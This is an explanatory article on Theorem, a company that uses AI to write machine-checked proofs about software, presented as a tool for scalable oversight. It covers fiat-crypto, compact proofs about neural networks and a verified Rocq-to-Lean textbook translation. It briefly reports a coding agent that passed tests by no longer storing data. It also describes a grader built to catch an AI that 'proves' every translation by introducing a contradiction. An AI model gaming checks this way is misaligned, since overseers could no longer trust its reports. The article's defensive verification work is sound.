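# Theorem: formal verification of AI-written code as scalable oversight

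## The company, its founders and the problem of checking AI-written code

Theorem is a San Francisco company that uses AI to write mathematical proofs about software. Jason Gross, who works on programming languages, and Rajashree Agrawal, a machine learning researcher, founded it in 2025. The company does formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) for every input the specification covers. Engineers have verified programs this way for decades, but the cost limited the practice to fields such as avionics, nuclear reactor controls and cryptographic protocols, according to VentureBeat's report on the company's seed funding.

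Gross and Agrawal think AI has brought that cost down far enough to change who can use formal verification. They also see verification as a way to keep control of AI, which now writes more code than people can read. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check directly.

### What a proof about a program establishes

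A function that sorts a list of numbers needs a stronger specification than the obvious one, which is that the output must run from smallest to largest. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order, and a proof that it does so would be valid.

So the specification needs a second condition, that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it only required every number in one list to appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. Formally, for a sorting function f and every list L, f(L) must be in order and must be a permutation of L. Each input then has exactly one right answer, and a single proof covers all of the infinitely many lists.

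Gaps like this occur in practice. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026), by the technology writer Ben Lorica, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests. The article also covers lean-zip, a data compression program that comes with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it always gives back the original. That guarantee is valuable but not enough on its own, because a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

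Gross (2021) explains in *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale*, an MIT doctoral thesis, that proofs about real code are mostly tedious case analysis with little mathematical insight, and that people who check them by hand make the same sort of mistakes as people who write code. People therefore prefer to write these proofs in proof assistants instead of on paper. Proof assistants are programs, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, that check every step of a proof.

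The proof assistant is also software and could have bugs, and adding another program to check it only raises the same problem again. The usual answer goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built an early proof checker called Automath in 1967. It is to put all the checking into one small core, the kernel, which people can hope to inspect by hand. The rest of the software can be large and unreliable, because the kernel will reject any bad proof it produces. Gross adds that the checker should be general enough to handle arbitrary mathematics, so that a bug in it is unlikely to let through the mistake in any particular proof.

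This design is what makes AI-written proofs usable, because nobody has to trust the author, whether that is a professor or a language model. But a proof assistant only checks that the proof establishes the statement. It cannot check that the statement is what anyone wanted, or that the mathematical model of the program matches the program that runs on a real machine. Specialists call the specification, the machine model and the checker the trusted base, because all three must be right for a checked proof to hold of the real program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the model.

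### Fifteen person-years of arithmetic

Gross came to this problem through cryptography, where the limits of testing are unusually clear. Some bugs in cryptographic code appear in as few as 19 out of 2^255 cases. Gross calculates that catching one by random testing within twenty years would take more than a thousand computers for every atom in the solar system. Faster computers would not solve the problem, because attackers could use them to break the encryption directly. Designers would then have to use larger numbers, and testing would become correspondingly harder.

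The code in question does arithmetic on very large integers. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server agree on a secret key, and the server proves its identity with a digital signature. Chlipala (2022), in *Fiat Cryptography*, points out that although these steps run only once per session, their speed matters because browsers open so many short connections. Both steps need arithmetic modulo a large prime, on numbers several hundred bits long, and a typical processor handles 64 bits at a time. Programmers therefore split each number into pieces, or "limbs". For the prime 2^255 − 19, one common scheme uses five of them:

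x = x₀ + 2^51·x₁ + 2^102·x₂ + 2^153·x₃ + 2^204·x₄

For years, experts wrote this code by hand, separately for each prime and processor word size. They kept track of possible overflows themselves and sometimes made mistakes. In the slides presenting their alternative, Erbsen and colleagues quote a bug report about OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Some steps in its code could overflow even though the comments said they could not, and the first fix was also wrong.

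That alternative is fiat-crypto, which Gross built at MIT with Andres Erbsen, Jade Philipoom, Robert Sloan and Adam Chlipala. Their 2019 paper, *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, describes a program that generates the low-level code along with a proof that it is correct. It works in stages:

1. A person writes the general algorithm, such as addition, on lists of digits of any length, and ignores the limits of the hardware. The proof of correctness is short at this level. If eval turns a list of digits into the number it stands for, the theorem for addition is eval(add(a, b)) = eval(a) + eval(b), and a simple induction proves it.
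2. Someone picks a particular prime and number of limbs. The proof assistant then works out everything that does not depend on the unknown inputs, a technique called partial evaluation. All the handling of lists disappears, and a plain sequence of additions and multiplications remains, much like what an expert would have written.
3. The generator computes how large each intermediate value can get. If two digits can each be as large as 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, which is one more than a 32-bit register can hold, so that sum gets a 64-bit variable.
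4. The generator prints the result as C code, which an ordinary compiler turns into machine code.

Erbsen and colleagues proved the compiler's passes correct once, so the proof of the general algorithm carries over to every version generated from it. In earlier work by other researchers, verifying multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 took 27 times as many hand-written assertions as verifying it modulo 2^127 − 1, with the same algorithm. Erbsen and colleagues generated competitively fast code for 80 different primes from one library. Users still have to trust Coq, the C compiler and the small program that prints the C code.

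Google put the code into BoringSSL, its cryptography library, and from there it reached Chrome and Android. Few verification projects, if any, have been more widely used. The paper estimates that by 2019 about half of all secure connections from web browsers used the code, since Chrome had around 60% of the market and 90% of connections relied on one of the two curves the team had supplied.

It also took fifteen person-years of work, by an estimate Gross gave VentureBeat. Other landmark projects were similarly laborious. Gross compares the verified compiler CompCert with the operating-system projects seL4 and CertiKOS and finds far more lines of proof than of code, typically several PhDs' worth for one piece of software. VentureBeat reports that there are often eight lines of proof for every line of code.

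Checking the proofs also took a lot of computer time, which is the actual subject of the thesis. Checking time tends to grow much faster than the size of the problem. A proof script might take a minute on the smallest realistic example and twenty hours on one twice that size, and might not finish within a year, or even a thousand years, after one more doubling. Gross's solution at the time was to automate proof-writing within a family of similar programs, as fiat-crypto does. Theorem is betting that AI can write the proofs for programs that don't belong to such a family.

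### The founders and the company

Agrawal contributed to this earlier work. In the thesis, Gross thanks Agrawal for finding "a much better story" for the research, and the two wrote *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, a paper on making proof tools handle larger systems, with three of the fiat-crypto team. Gross joined the core development team of Coq in June 2021, according to Gross's *Curriculum vitae*, and so helps maintain the kind of tool Theorem depends on.

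Agrawal took a less academic route. According to the profile *Rajashree Agrawal* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Agrawal dropped out of high school in India and then worked in quantitative trading and mathematics education. Since 2023 Agrawal has worked on AI alignment, including adversarial robustness, forecasts of AI's ability to do research, and mechanistic interpretability (explaining a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute). The two founders worked together on mechanistic interpretability. At Theorem, Agrawal focuses on training the models that write proofs.

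The company was in the Spring 2025 batch of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In late January 2026 it announced $6 million in seed funding. Khosla Ventures led the round, and Y Combinator, e14, SAIF and Halcyon also invested. Angel investors included Blake Borgesson, a co-founder of the drug discovery company Recursion Pharmaceuticals, and Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Tezos. Theorem had four employees at the time. It planned to spend the money on staff and on computing power for training, and to look for customers in robotics, renewable energy, cryptocurrency and drug synthesis.

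It is unclear how much of this money comes from AI safety funders. Halcyon Futures would be a natural backer. It combines a nonprofit with an investment fund, and The Delphi Podcast introduces its founder, Mike McCormick, as someone who left venture capital to work on AI safety and security. In MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, Matican, one of its investors, lists "frontier AI verification and control" among the fund's interests. But Startup Intros' *Halcyon Venture Partners* credits the Theorem deal to a different Halcyon, whose other listed investments are companies called Occupi and TadHealth. Such databases sometimes confuse firms with similar names, so the listing is weak evidence. Khosla Ventures and Y Combinator invest in technology companies generally.

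Y Combinator's *Theorem* also lists a team of four and four open jobs, two of which pay $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Its slogan for the company is "Program verification so even your systems engineers can vibecode". Vibecoding means letting an AI write a program without looking closely at the result. Systems engineers have good reason to avoid this, because all other software runs on what they build. The company later worked with Anthropic on a much larger verification project, published in October 2026.

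### The argument for proofs as oversight

The company's case comes down to a short argument:

- AI writes code faster than people can review it.
- A machine can check a proof, whoever wrote it.
- AI now makes proofs cheap to write.
- So people need to review only the specifications.

Few programmers would dispute that code review has become the bottleneck. Gross told VentureBeat that, if asked to review 60,000 lines of code, "I wouldn't know how to do it." The trading firm Jane Street has reached a similar view and is building a formal methods team, after years of thinking the techniques weren't worth the cost for its own software. Like Theorem, it says that AI agents have made the methods easier to use and that checking code has become more of a constraint. Jane Street is not wholly disinterested, since Theorem says some of its team used to work there, but it is paying for its formal methods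 team itself.

The claim about cheap proofs would have looked weak when the company started. A LessWrong post, *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI*, reported results on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a successful proof 3.6% of the time. In November 2026, Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream, and that Anthropic's Claude had produced a billion lines of Rocq for a single project. That project was the one with Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues directly for the claim about cheap proofs, though both of Theorem's founders co-wrote it.

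None of this supports the company's largest claim, that it trains models that make program verification "10,000 times faster". The claim appears in a copy of the company's description in the investor database Altss (*Theorem*), which gives no baseline for it. The largest speed-up on Theorem's research page is 350 times, for a verified translation of a textbook's 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean, and the human figure in that comparison is an estimate. Verification also takes more than writing proofs quickly. The developers of Lean (2026) noted in June that one standard approach, in which a tool turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove, had not yet scaled in proof assistants. They cited the experience of Chlipala's group with Rocq, which is where Gross first ran into the problem.

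Reviewing only the specification is less work than reviewing the program if the specification is much shorter, as it is for sorting or modular arithmetic, where the correct result can be defined mathematically in a line or two. Plenty of software has no such short definition. The reviewer also has to notice what the specification leaves out, which is harder than spotting an error in what it includes. For example, it is easy to see that "the output is in order" is true of a sorted list, but it takes a moment longer to realize that a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement.

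Gross's second argument is about security. AI is making it much easier to find and exploit flaws, so defenders need what Gross calls "asymmetric defense", protection that doesn't require more work each time attackers improve. Hunting for bugs doesn't provide this, because attackers can use the same AI to hunt and need only one bug that the defender missed. A proof that a certain kind of flaw is absent remains valid however good attackers get. Gross expects verification to be the only defense that lasts more than a few generations of models, and told VentureBeat that leaving it out of critical systems might now count as gross negligence.

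This is right about flaws that the theorem covers, but attackers can exploit others. For example, Fiat-crypto's proofs establish that its code computes the correct numbers. Even when it does, an attacker can sometimes recover a secret key by measuring how long the computation takes. Erbsen and colleagues guard against this by using only operations that take the same time for every input on many common compilers and processors. The proofs don't cover the assumption that this holds on a given machine.

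## Compact proofs about neural networks

Before founding Theorem, Gross and Agrawal worked on proving properties of neural networks. This is harder than verifying ordinary code. The structure of a sorting program suggests how to prove it correct, but a neural network is a long list of numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted until the outputs are right. Reading the weights doesn't reveal why they produce those outputs.

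Most earlier proofs about networks concerned local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) aimed to prove statements about all inputs, such as a guarantee that a network answers correctly at least 95% of the time. Running the network on every possible input would prove such a statement, but most networks have far too many possible inputs. A compact proof establishes a bound on performance with far less computation. Gross and colleagues tried to find such proofs through mechanistic interpretability, since someone who knows how a network arrives at its answers should be able to skip most of the checking.

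Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program, or verifier, takes a network's weights and returns a number. The theorem states that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M), for every network M with the same architecture

Once people have proved the theorem, they can run the verifier on any number of networks, much as one fiat-crypto proof covers many primes. The verifier can use a theory about how the network works, and a wrong theory can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy is useless because it holds for every network, and researchers call such bounds vacuous. Gross and colleagues judged their proofs by how much computation the verifier needed and how close the bound came to the true accuracy.

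### The largest of four numbers

The team tested the method on small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that had learned to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried the method on 604 more with other values of K.

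Each network has a single attention head, which gives every input number a weight and adds up the numbers' contributions to the output, scaled by those weights. The QK circuit sets the weights, and the OV circuit determines the contributions. The last number can also affect the output through a direct path that bypasses the head.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks had learned a simple method. The QK circuit gives larger numbers more weight. Each step up multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 13 gets about 40 times as much weight as 10. Through the OV circuit, each number mainly raises its own score as the answer. This copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter. The hard cases are near-ties such as 50, 49, 49, 49, where the 50 gets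 only a little more than half of the total weight.

The first shortcut replaces sequences of four different numbers with sequences of three. Suppose the input is 50, 12, 31, 40, and consider one wrong answer, 45. The network prefers 45 to 50 only if a certain sum S is positive. Leaving order aside, S has one term for each input number, and that term doesn't depend on the other numbers, except for the last one. It follows that

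S(50, 12, 31, 40) = ½ S(50, 12, 12, 40) + ½ S(50, 31, 31, 40)

If the network gets both sequences on the right-hand side correct, both of those sums are negative, so the sum on the left is too. The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences of the largest number, the last number and one other. For each of these triples, of which there are at most 64^3 = 262,144, it must also account for how many times the third number appears. It assumes the least favourable order. This "cubic" proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average, with about four million times less computation than brute force.

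To get below 64^3, the verifier looks at pairs of numbers, of which there are 64^2 = 4,096, and relies on details of the method the model learned. The model gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest, whichever they are, so the verifier can treat all of them like the worst one. It also breaks calculations that involve three varying quantities into pieces that involve two, and assumes the worst case for each piece. These worst cases may be incompatible. To find a lower bound for f(x, y) + g(y, z), for example, the verifier might minimize f and g separately and use a different y in each. If g depends mostly on y, it helps to move g's average over z into the first piece, which leaves only a small remainder in the second. This raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

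The team tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The results for the main strategies follow, with the amount of computation rounded to a power of two.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
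| Sub-cubic, simplified QK circuit | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK circuit and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |

The last two strategies approximate parts of the network with simpler patterns. At this size they save no computation and only weaken the bound.

### Understanding and unexplained error

The final column of the table counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation behind the proof is right. Brute force uses no explanation, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of about 16.8 million inputs, or 2^30 parameters. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer parameters unexplained, and Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs require understanding. This is partly true by construction, since a verifier has to examine whatever the explanation leaves open. Stronger evidence comes from the calculation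 they couldn't shorten, which they didn't fully understand. They knew that the OV circuit copies numbers, but not how its matrices combine to do so, so they had to multiply the matrices out in full.

They also found that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, even between proofs of the same length. Several strategies describe the QK circuit by a single pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", which fits some of the 151 networks better than others. The guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when the fit was better, and in the clearest case the fit accounted for 41% of the variation. This suggests using the proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, uses the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity.

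The main obstacle is that small errors add up. The QK circuit is a product of several matrices, and a one-pattern approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But when the team approximated the matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the error by orders of magnitude, which made the bound worthless.

If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

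### Addition, permutations and story-writing

The networks in that study had no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that language models use alongside attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with MLP layers in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but they established the relation between the two only by trying every input.

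Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ from −π to π

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, k is a multiple of 2π/59, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

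The explanation let the team bound the layer's error without running the inputs, in time proportional to the number of parameters. For the main network, the proved bounds on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, where anything below 1 counts as informative. The actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The interpretation was therefore very good, but the proof captured only part of it because the team had no computationally efficient way to show how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles cancel. The bounds apply to how well the layer computes the integral and don't guarantee the network's accuracy.

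Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did get accuracy guarantees in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Their networks, which Gross helped to analyse, take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 input pairs. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combined them.

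Their verifier first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, running it once gives the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one on all inputs. The verifier then calculates how far the real network can deviate from the ideal one and counts the inputs on which the deviation is too small to change the answer.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Inspection showed that many of these departed from the explanation, so the failed proofs had exposed real gaps in it. A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues point out that this isn't strong evidence against that explanation, because they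 may have been needlessly pessimistic in turning it into a proof.

In all of this work, people had to design a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which lists Theorem among its affiliations and Gross as a contact, describes a way to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity, at many layers at once, as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would work on any network that has one. The recipe goes through the network layer by layer:

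error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n−1) + new error in layer n

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow about a thousandfold.

The experiments mainly used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They produced informative bounds for individual MLP layers but none for a whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalizing this during training produced crosscoders that kept 63% of their performance in one layer when each neuron could use only its strongest feature, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders. This makes the features easier to reason about, but researchers still can't prove a guarantee for even a small language model.

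### Can proofs about AI systems scale?

One response to the accumulation of errors is to accept an estimate instead of a proof. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the original compact proofs project, has developed the idea of heuristic arguments, which its founder, Paul Christiano, set out in 2022 with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to connect them, and then revises the estimate. For the 100 small errors, it would give a total of about 0.1 instead of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest using this approach in their own work. However, the estimate could fail badly if an attacker searches for inputs that push the errors in the same direction.

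Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, would rather replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a system that works out the algorithm a network has learned, writes it as a Python program and proves the program correct for all inputs. Tegmark calls the example, adding numbers, a toy. The approach avoids the problem of errors because the proof is about the program, but a person or an AI must first recover the whole algorithm.

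Two leading laboratories now give less priority to recovering whole algorithms. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need ways to inspect it soon.

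Some researchers have become more optimistic. Cammarata, of Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, reports that neurons have short descriptions that predict when they will fire. If this holds up, it would remove one obstacle to compact proofs, though probably not the largest one. The earlier explanations that Wu and colleagues examined were also right about individual neurons, but they lacked a precise account of how the neurons work together, and without that the guarantee was 0%.

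Proofs about AI systems also need a specification, and "don't harm anyone" is harder to state precisely than "output the largest of four numbers." *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets that specification. One of its examples is a proof that the risk from a DNA synthesis machine stays below a set limit. Gross and colleagues cite the paper as part of their motivation.

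Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification ruled out only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

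A commenter on the post replied that this is a much bigger task than anyone had proposed, since proving that a machine can't synthesize certain listed pathogens doesn't require a model of the body. That seems right, but such a proof also guarantees less, because a dangerous sequence might not be on the list.

Steve Omohundro, who had argued for provable safety in a paper with Tegmark, said in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental because even simple forms of self-verification are computationally intractable. Omohundro's point also answers part of this argument, since such results concern the hardest cases, which designers can try to avoid.

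Good design doesn't help as much with effects on systems that somebody else built. Another participant in that discussion accepted that a program can come with a proof that it has no buffer overflows (a common security flaw), or that it always behaves as specified. But suppose the program talks to a remote database server, and some sequence of harmless-looking requests would trigger an unknown bug in the server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, including its bugs.

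Another commenter asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely. Omohundro described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks by having AI write software and hardware designs along with proofs of specified security properties. Even some critics of the broader programme like this idea. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

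## How Theorem tests and verifies software

Theorem works on that narrower goal by applying proofs to ordinary software, and it has published two methods for doing so. In October 2025 it described how to use the structure of a proof to make testing more efficient. In February 2026 it described how to have AI translate programs and prove the translations correct.

### Testing a property in parts

A conventional test runs a program on an input a programmer chose and compares the result with a known answer. A property-based test takes a statement that should be true for every input and checks it on many generated inputs. For the sorting function, a testing tool might generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A proof can start from the same specification of what the function should do.

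Programmers already write many tests of this kind. Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, collected 11,039 of them from public code on GitHub and used AI to turn 2,772 of those tests into 9,415 verification problems in Lean.

Property-based tests are bad at finding rare bugs. If a bug affects one input in a million, it takes about a million random tests to find it, and a bug ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* introduces a method called fractional proof decomposition, whose cost is supposed to grow only with the logarithm of the bug's rarity. It works as follows:

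1. State the property that the whole program should have.
2. Split it into smaller properties that together imply it, and split those again if necessary.
3. Test each small property on random inputs.

Fractional proof decomposition stops splitting once sampling the pieces takes little compute, whereas a complete proof would continue until a machine could check every piece. Theorem describes the method as a combination of property-based testing and partial evaluation, the technique that fiat-crypto uses to specialize its code to one prime.

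Theorem's example is a bug at Anthropic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random. Top-K sampling limits the choice to the K most likely tokens. Finding exactly those K can be slow, so Anthropic used an approximate method on Google's TPU chips. According to Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a code change on August 25, 2025 triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for those chips. InfoQ (2025) reported that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

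Anthropic says its evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The finished text therefore didn't reliably show whether each step had worked, which is a good reason to test the steps separately.

Splitting a property into smaller ones can make it easier to test. As a simplified example, suppose an approximate method divides the tokens into groups, keeps the most likely token in each group and chooses among these winners. It may miss some of the top K tokens if several are in the same group, but it should never lose the single most likely token. This holds if each group's winner is its most likely token and the final selection includes the most likely winner. A tester can check either of these smaller properties without running the language model.

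Theorem wrote its tests from the general specification of top-K sampling, without using the code that reproduces the bug. But the bug was public before Theorem's post of October 7, since Willison had written about Anthropic's report on September 17. VentureBeat later wrote that the approach "recently identified a bug that slipped past testing at Anthropic". This is misleading, because Theorem showed only that its tests would have caught the bug.

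In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, one commenter objected that it is easy to claim improvements when you already know they are possible, and that the hard part is knowing where to spend the effort. The criticism is fair, because a large codebase has thousands of functions and Theorem knew which one to test. Finding unknown bugs would be more impressive. The later project with Anthropic on 123 open-source libraries did find some, though it used proofs.

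### When the cost is logarithmic

Suppose a bug appears only when six independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in ten. Random tests of the whole program hit the bug about once in a million samples. If a tester can check each condition separately, it takes ten samples on average to find an input that meets each one, or 60 in total. Similarly, a combination lock with six wheels has a million combinations, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, a thief could open it in at most 60 tries.

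In general, if there are m conditions and each has probability q, the bug has probability p = q^m, and the average numbers of samples are

whole program: 1/p

separate parts: m/q = log(1/p) / (q · log(1/q))

Adding three more conditions with q = 1/10 makes the bug a thousand times rarer. The first number grows from a million to a billion, while the second grows only from 60 to 90.

The number of samples is logarithmic only if the program is split in a way that makes failures common, and finding such a split takes some understanding of the program. If the sub-properties together imply the whole property, at least one of them must fail whenever the whole program does, but it may fail just as rarely. For example, if one component works perfectly except when all six conditions hold, testing that component alone still takes about a million samples.

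In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter questioned Theorem's description of proofs as computationally impractical, since checking a proof usually takes little computation. Gross replied that finding one can take a lot. Fully general automatic methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables and lines in a function, and avoiding this may be equivalent to understanding the code in detail. Gross cited the work on compact proofs in support.

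Testing a part by itself can also hide a bug. The generated inputs may not resemble what the part receives in the real program. Compilers optimize neighbouring operations together, so an operation can become different machine code when a tester compiles it alone, which can hide a compiler bug like Anthropic's. Any sample of inputs can also miss a failure. If a part fails on one input in a thousand, 60 random tests will miss the failure 94% of the time.

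Outsiders have had little evidence of how well the method works in practice. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter on LessWrong, criticized Theorem for being "a little coy with the details". The writer considered leaving the company out, but was optimistic about it because of unpublished demonstrations.

### Translating a textbook

Theorem's *lf-lean* uses complete proofs instead of sampling. It is a translation of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean, with a machine-checked proof that each of the 1,276 translated statements matches the original. VentureBeat called the project SFBench. The AI translated the book's theorem statements but not their proofs, so the Lean versions can also serve as exercises for testing AI.

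Theorem built what it calls a task-level specification generator, a program that writes the correctness specification for every instance of one kind of task, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications by hand. Translation suits this approach because the original code already defines what the new code should do. Reviewing the generator once takes the same amount of human work however many programs there are, or O(1), whereas writing or reviewing a specification for each of n programs takes work proportional to n, or O(n).

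The generator for this task is part of a system called rocq-dove, which works in five steps:

1. It reads the Rocq source and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent translates the source into Lean.
3. An existing tool, rocq-lean-import, converts the Lean code back into Rocq. This is necessary because the theorem compares two pieces of Rocq.
4. The agent writes a proof in Rocq that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
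5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the required theorem and that it makes no unsupported assumptions. If anything fails, the agent tries again.

The grader also guards against a subtler trick, in which an AI introduces a contradiction and, because anything follows from a contradiction, can "prove" every translation correct. For example, suppose the source assumes that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without constructing them. An AI could define the real numbers as the empty set and keep the assumptions, which would then contradict each other.

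Theorem also had to decide what "equivalent" means. Strict equality is too strong, because Rocq treats identical definitions of a data type in two different files as two different types. The usual alternative is isomorphism. Types A and B are isomorphic, written A ≅ B, if there are functions to: A → B and from: B → A that undo each other:

from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b

A value a then corresponds to b if to(a) = b.

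This standard is too weak for propositions. Proof assistants treat a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, and Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. Every true proposition therefore has exactly one member, so all true propositions are isomorphic. By this standard, "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" as long as the compiler could be proved correct.

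So Theorem requires the parts to match too. If the original has the form F(A, B), the translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), with A ≅ A′ and B ≅ B′. F and F′ must also agree on all other matching inputs:

if C ≅ C′ and D ≅ D′, then F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′)

A translation of the claim that the compiler is correct now needs counterparts for both the compiler and "is correct". The counterpart for "is correct" also has to give equivalent results for other compilers.

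The easiest way for an AI to pass such a strict test is to copy the structure of the original, even where a Lean programmer would write something different. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, calls this a "(very big) caveat". About 6,000 lines of Rocq became 25,000 lines of Lean, partly because the models often rewrote standard definitions instead of reusing them. That would be a serious problem in code that people have to maintain. Benjamin Pierce, who wrote the original textbooks, is helping to produce an edition called *Software Foundations in Lean*. Its version of *Logical Foundations* is complete, and students who want to learn from the book in Lean can use that instead.

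### What the models could and couldn't do

AI agents translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Six of the other 39 were too hard for them and held up the remaining 33. Theorem's staff solved the six by hand in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the other 33. VentureBeat's article, however, describes all the proofs as automatic.

More than 90% of the statements depend on at least one earlier statement, and one depends on 61. When a model tried to translate and verify a statement together with everything it depended on, each additional dependency cut the number of successes to about a third. At that rate, nine more dependencies make success roughly 20,000 times rarer. Theorem saw no successes with more than nine dependencies.

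Theorem solved this by working through the book in order. The agent received earlier translations that had passed the checks, and only had to translate and verify the new statement. The proof assistant made sure the pieces fitted together. Programmers divide large systems in much the same way.

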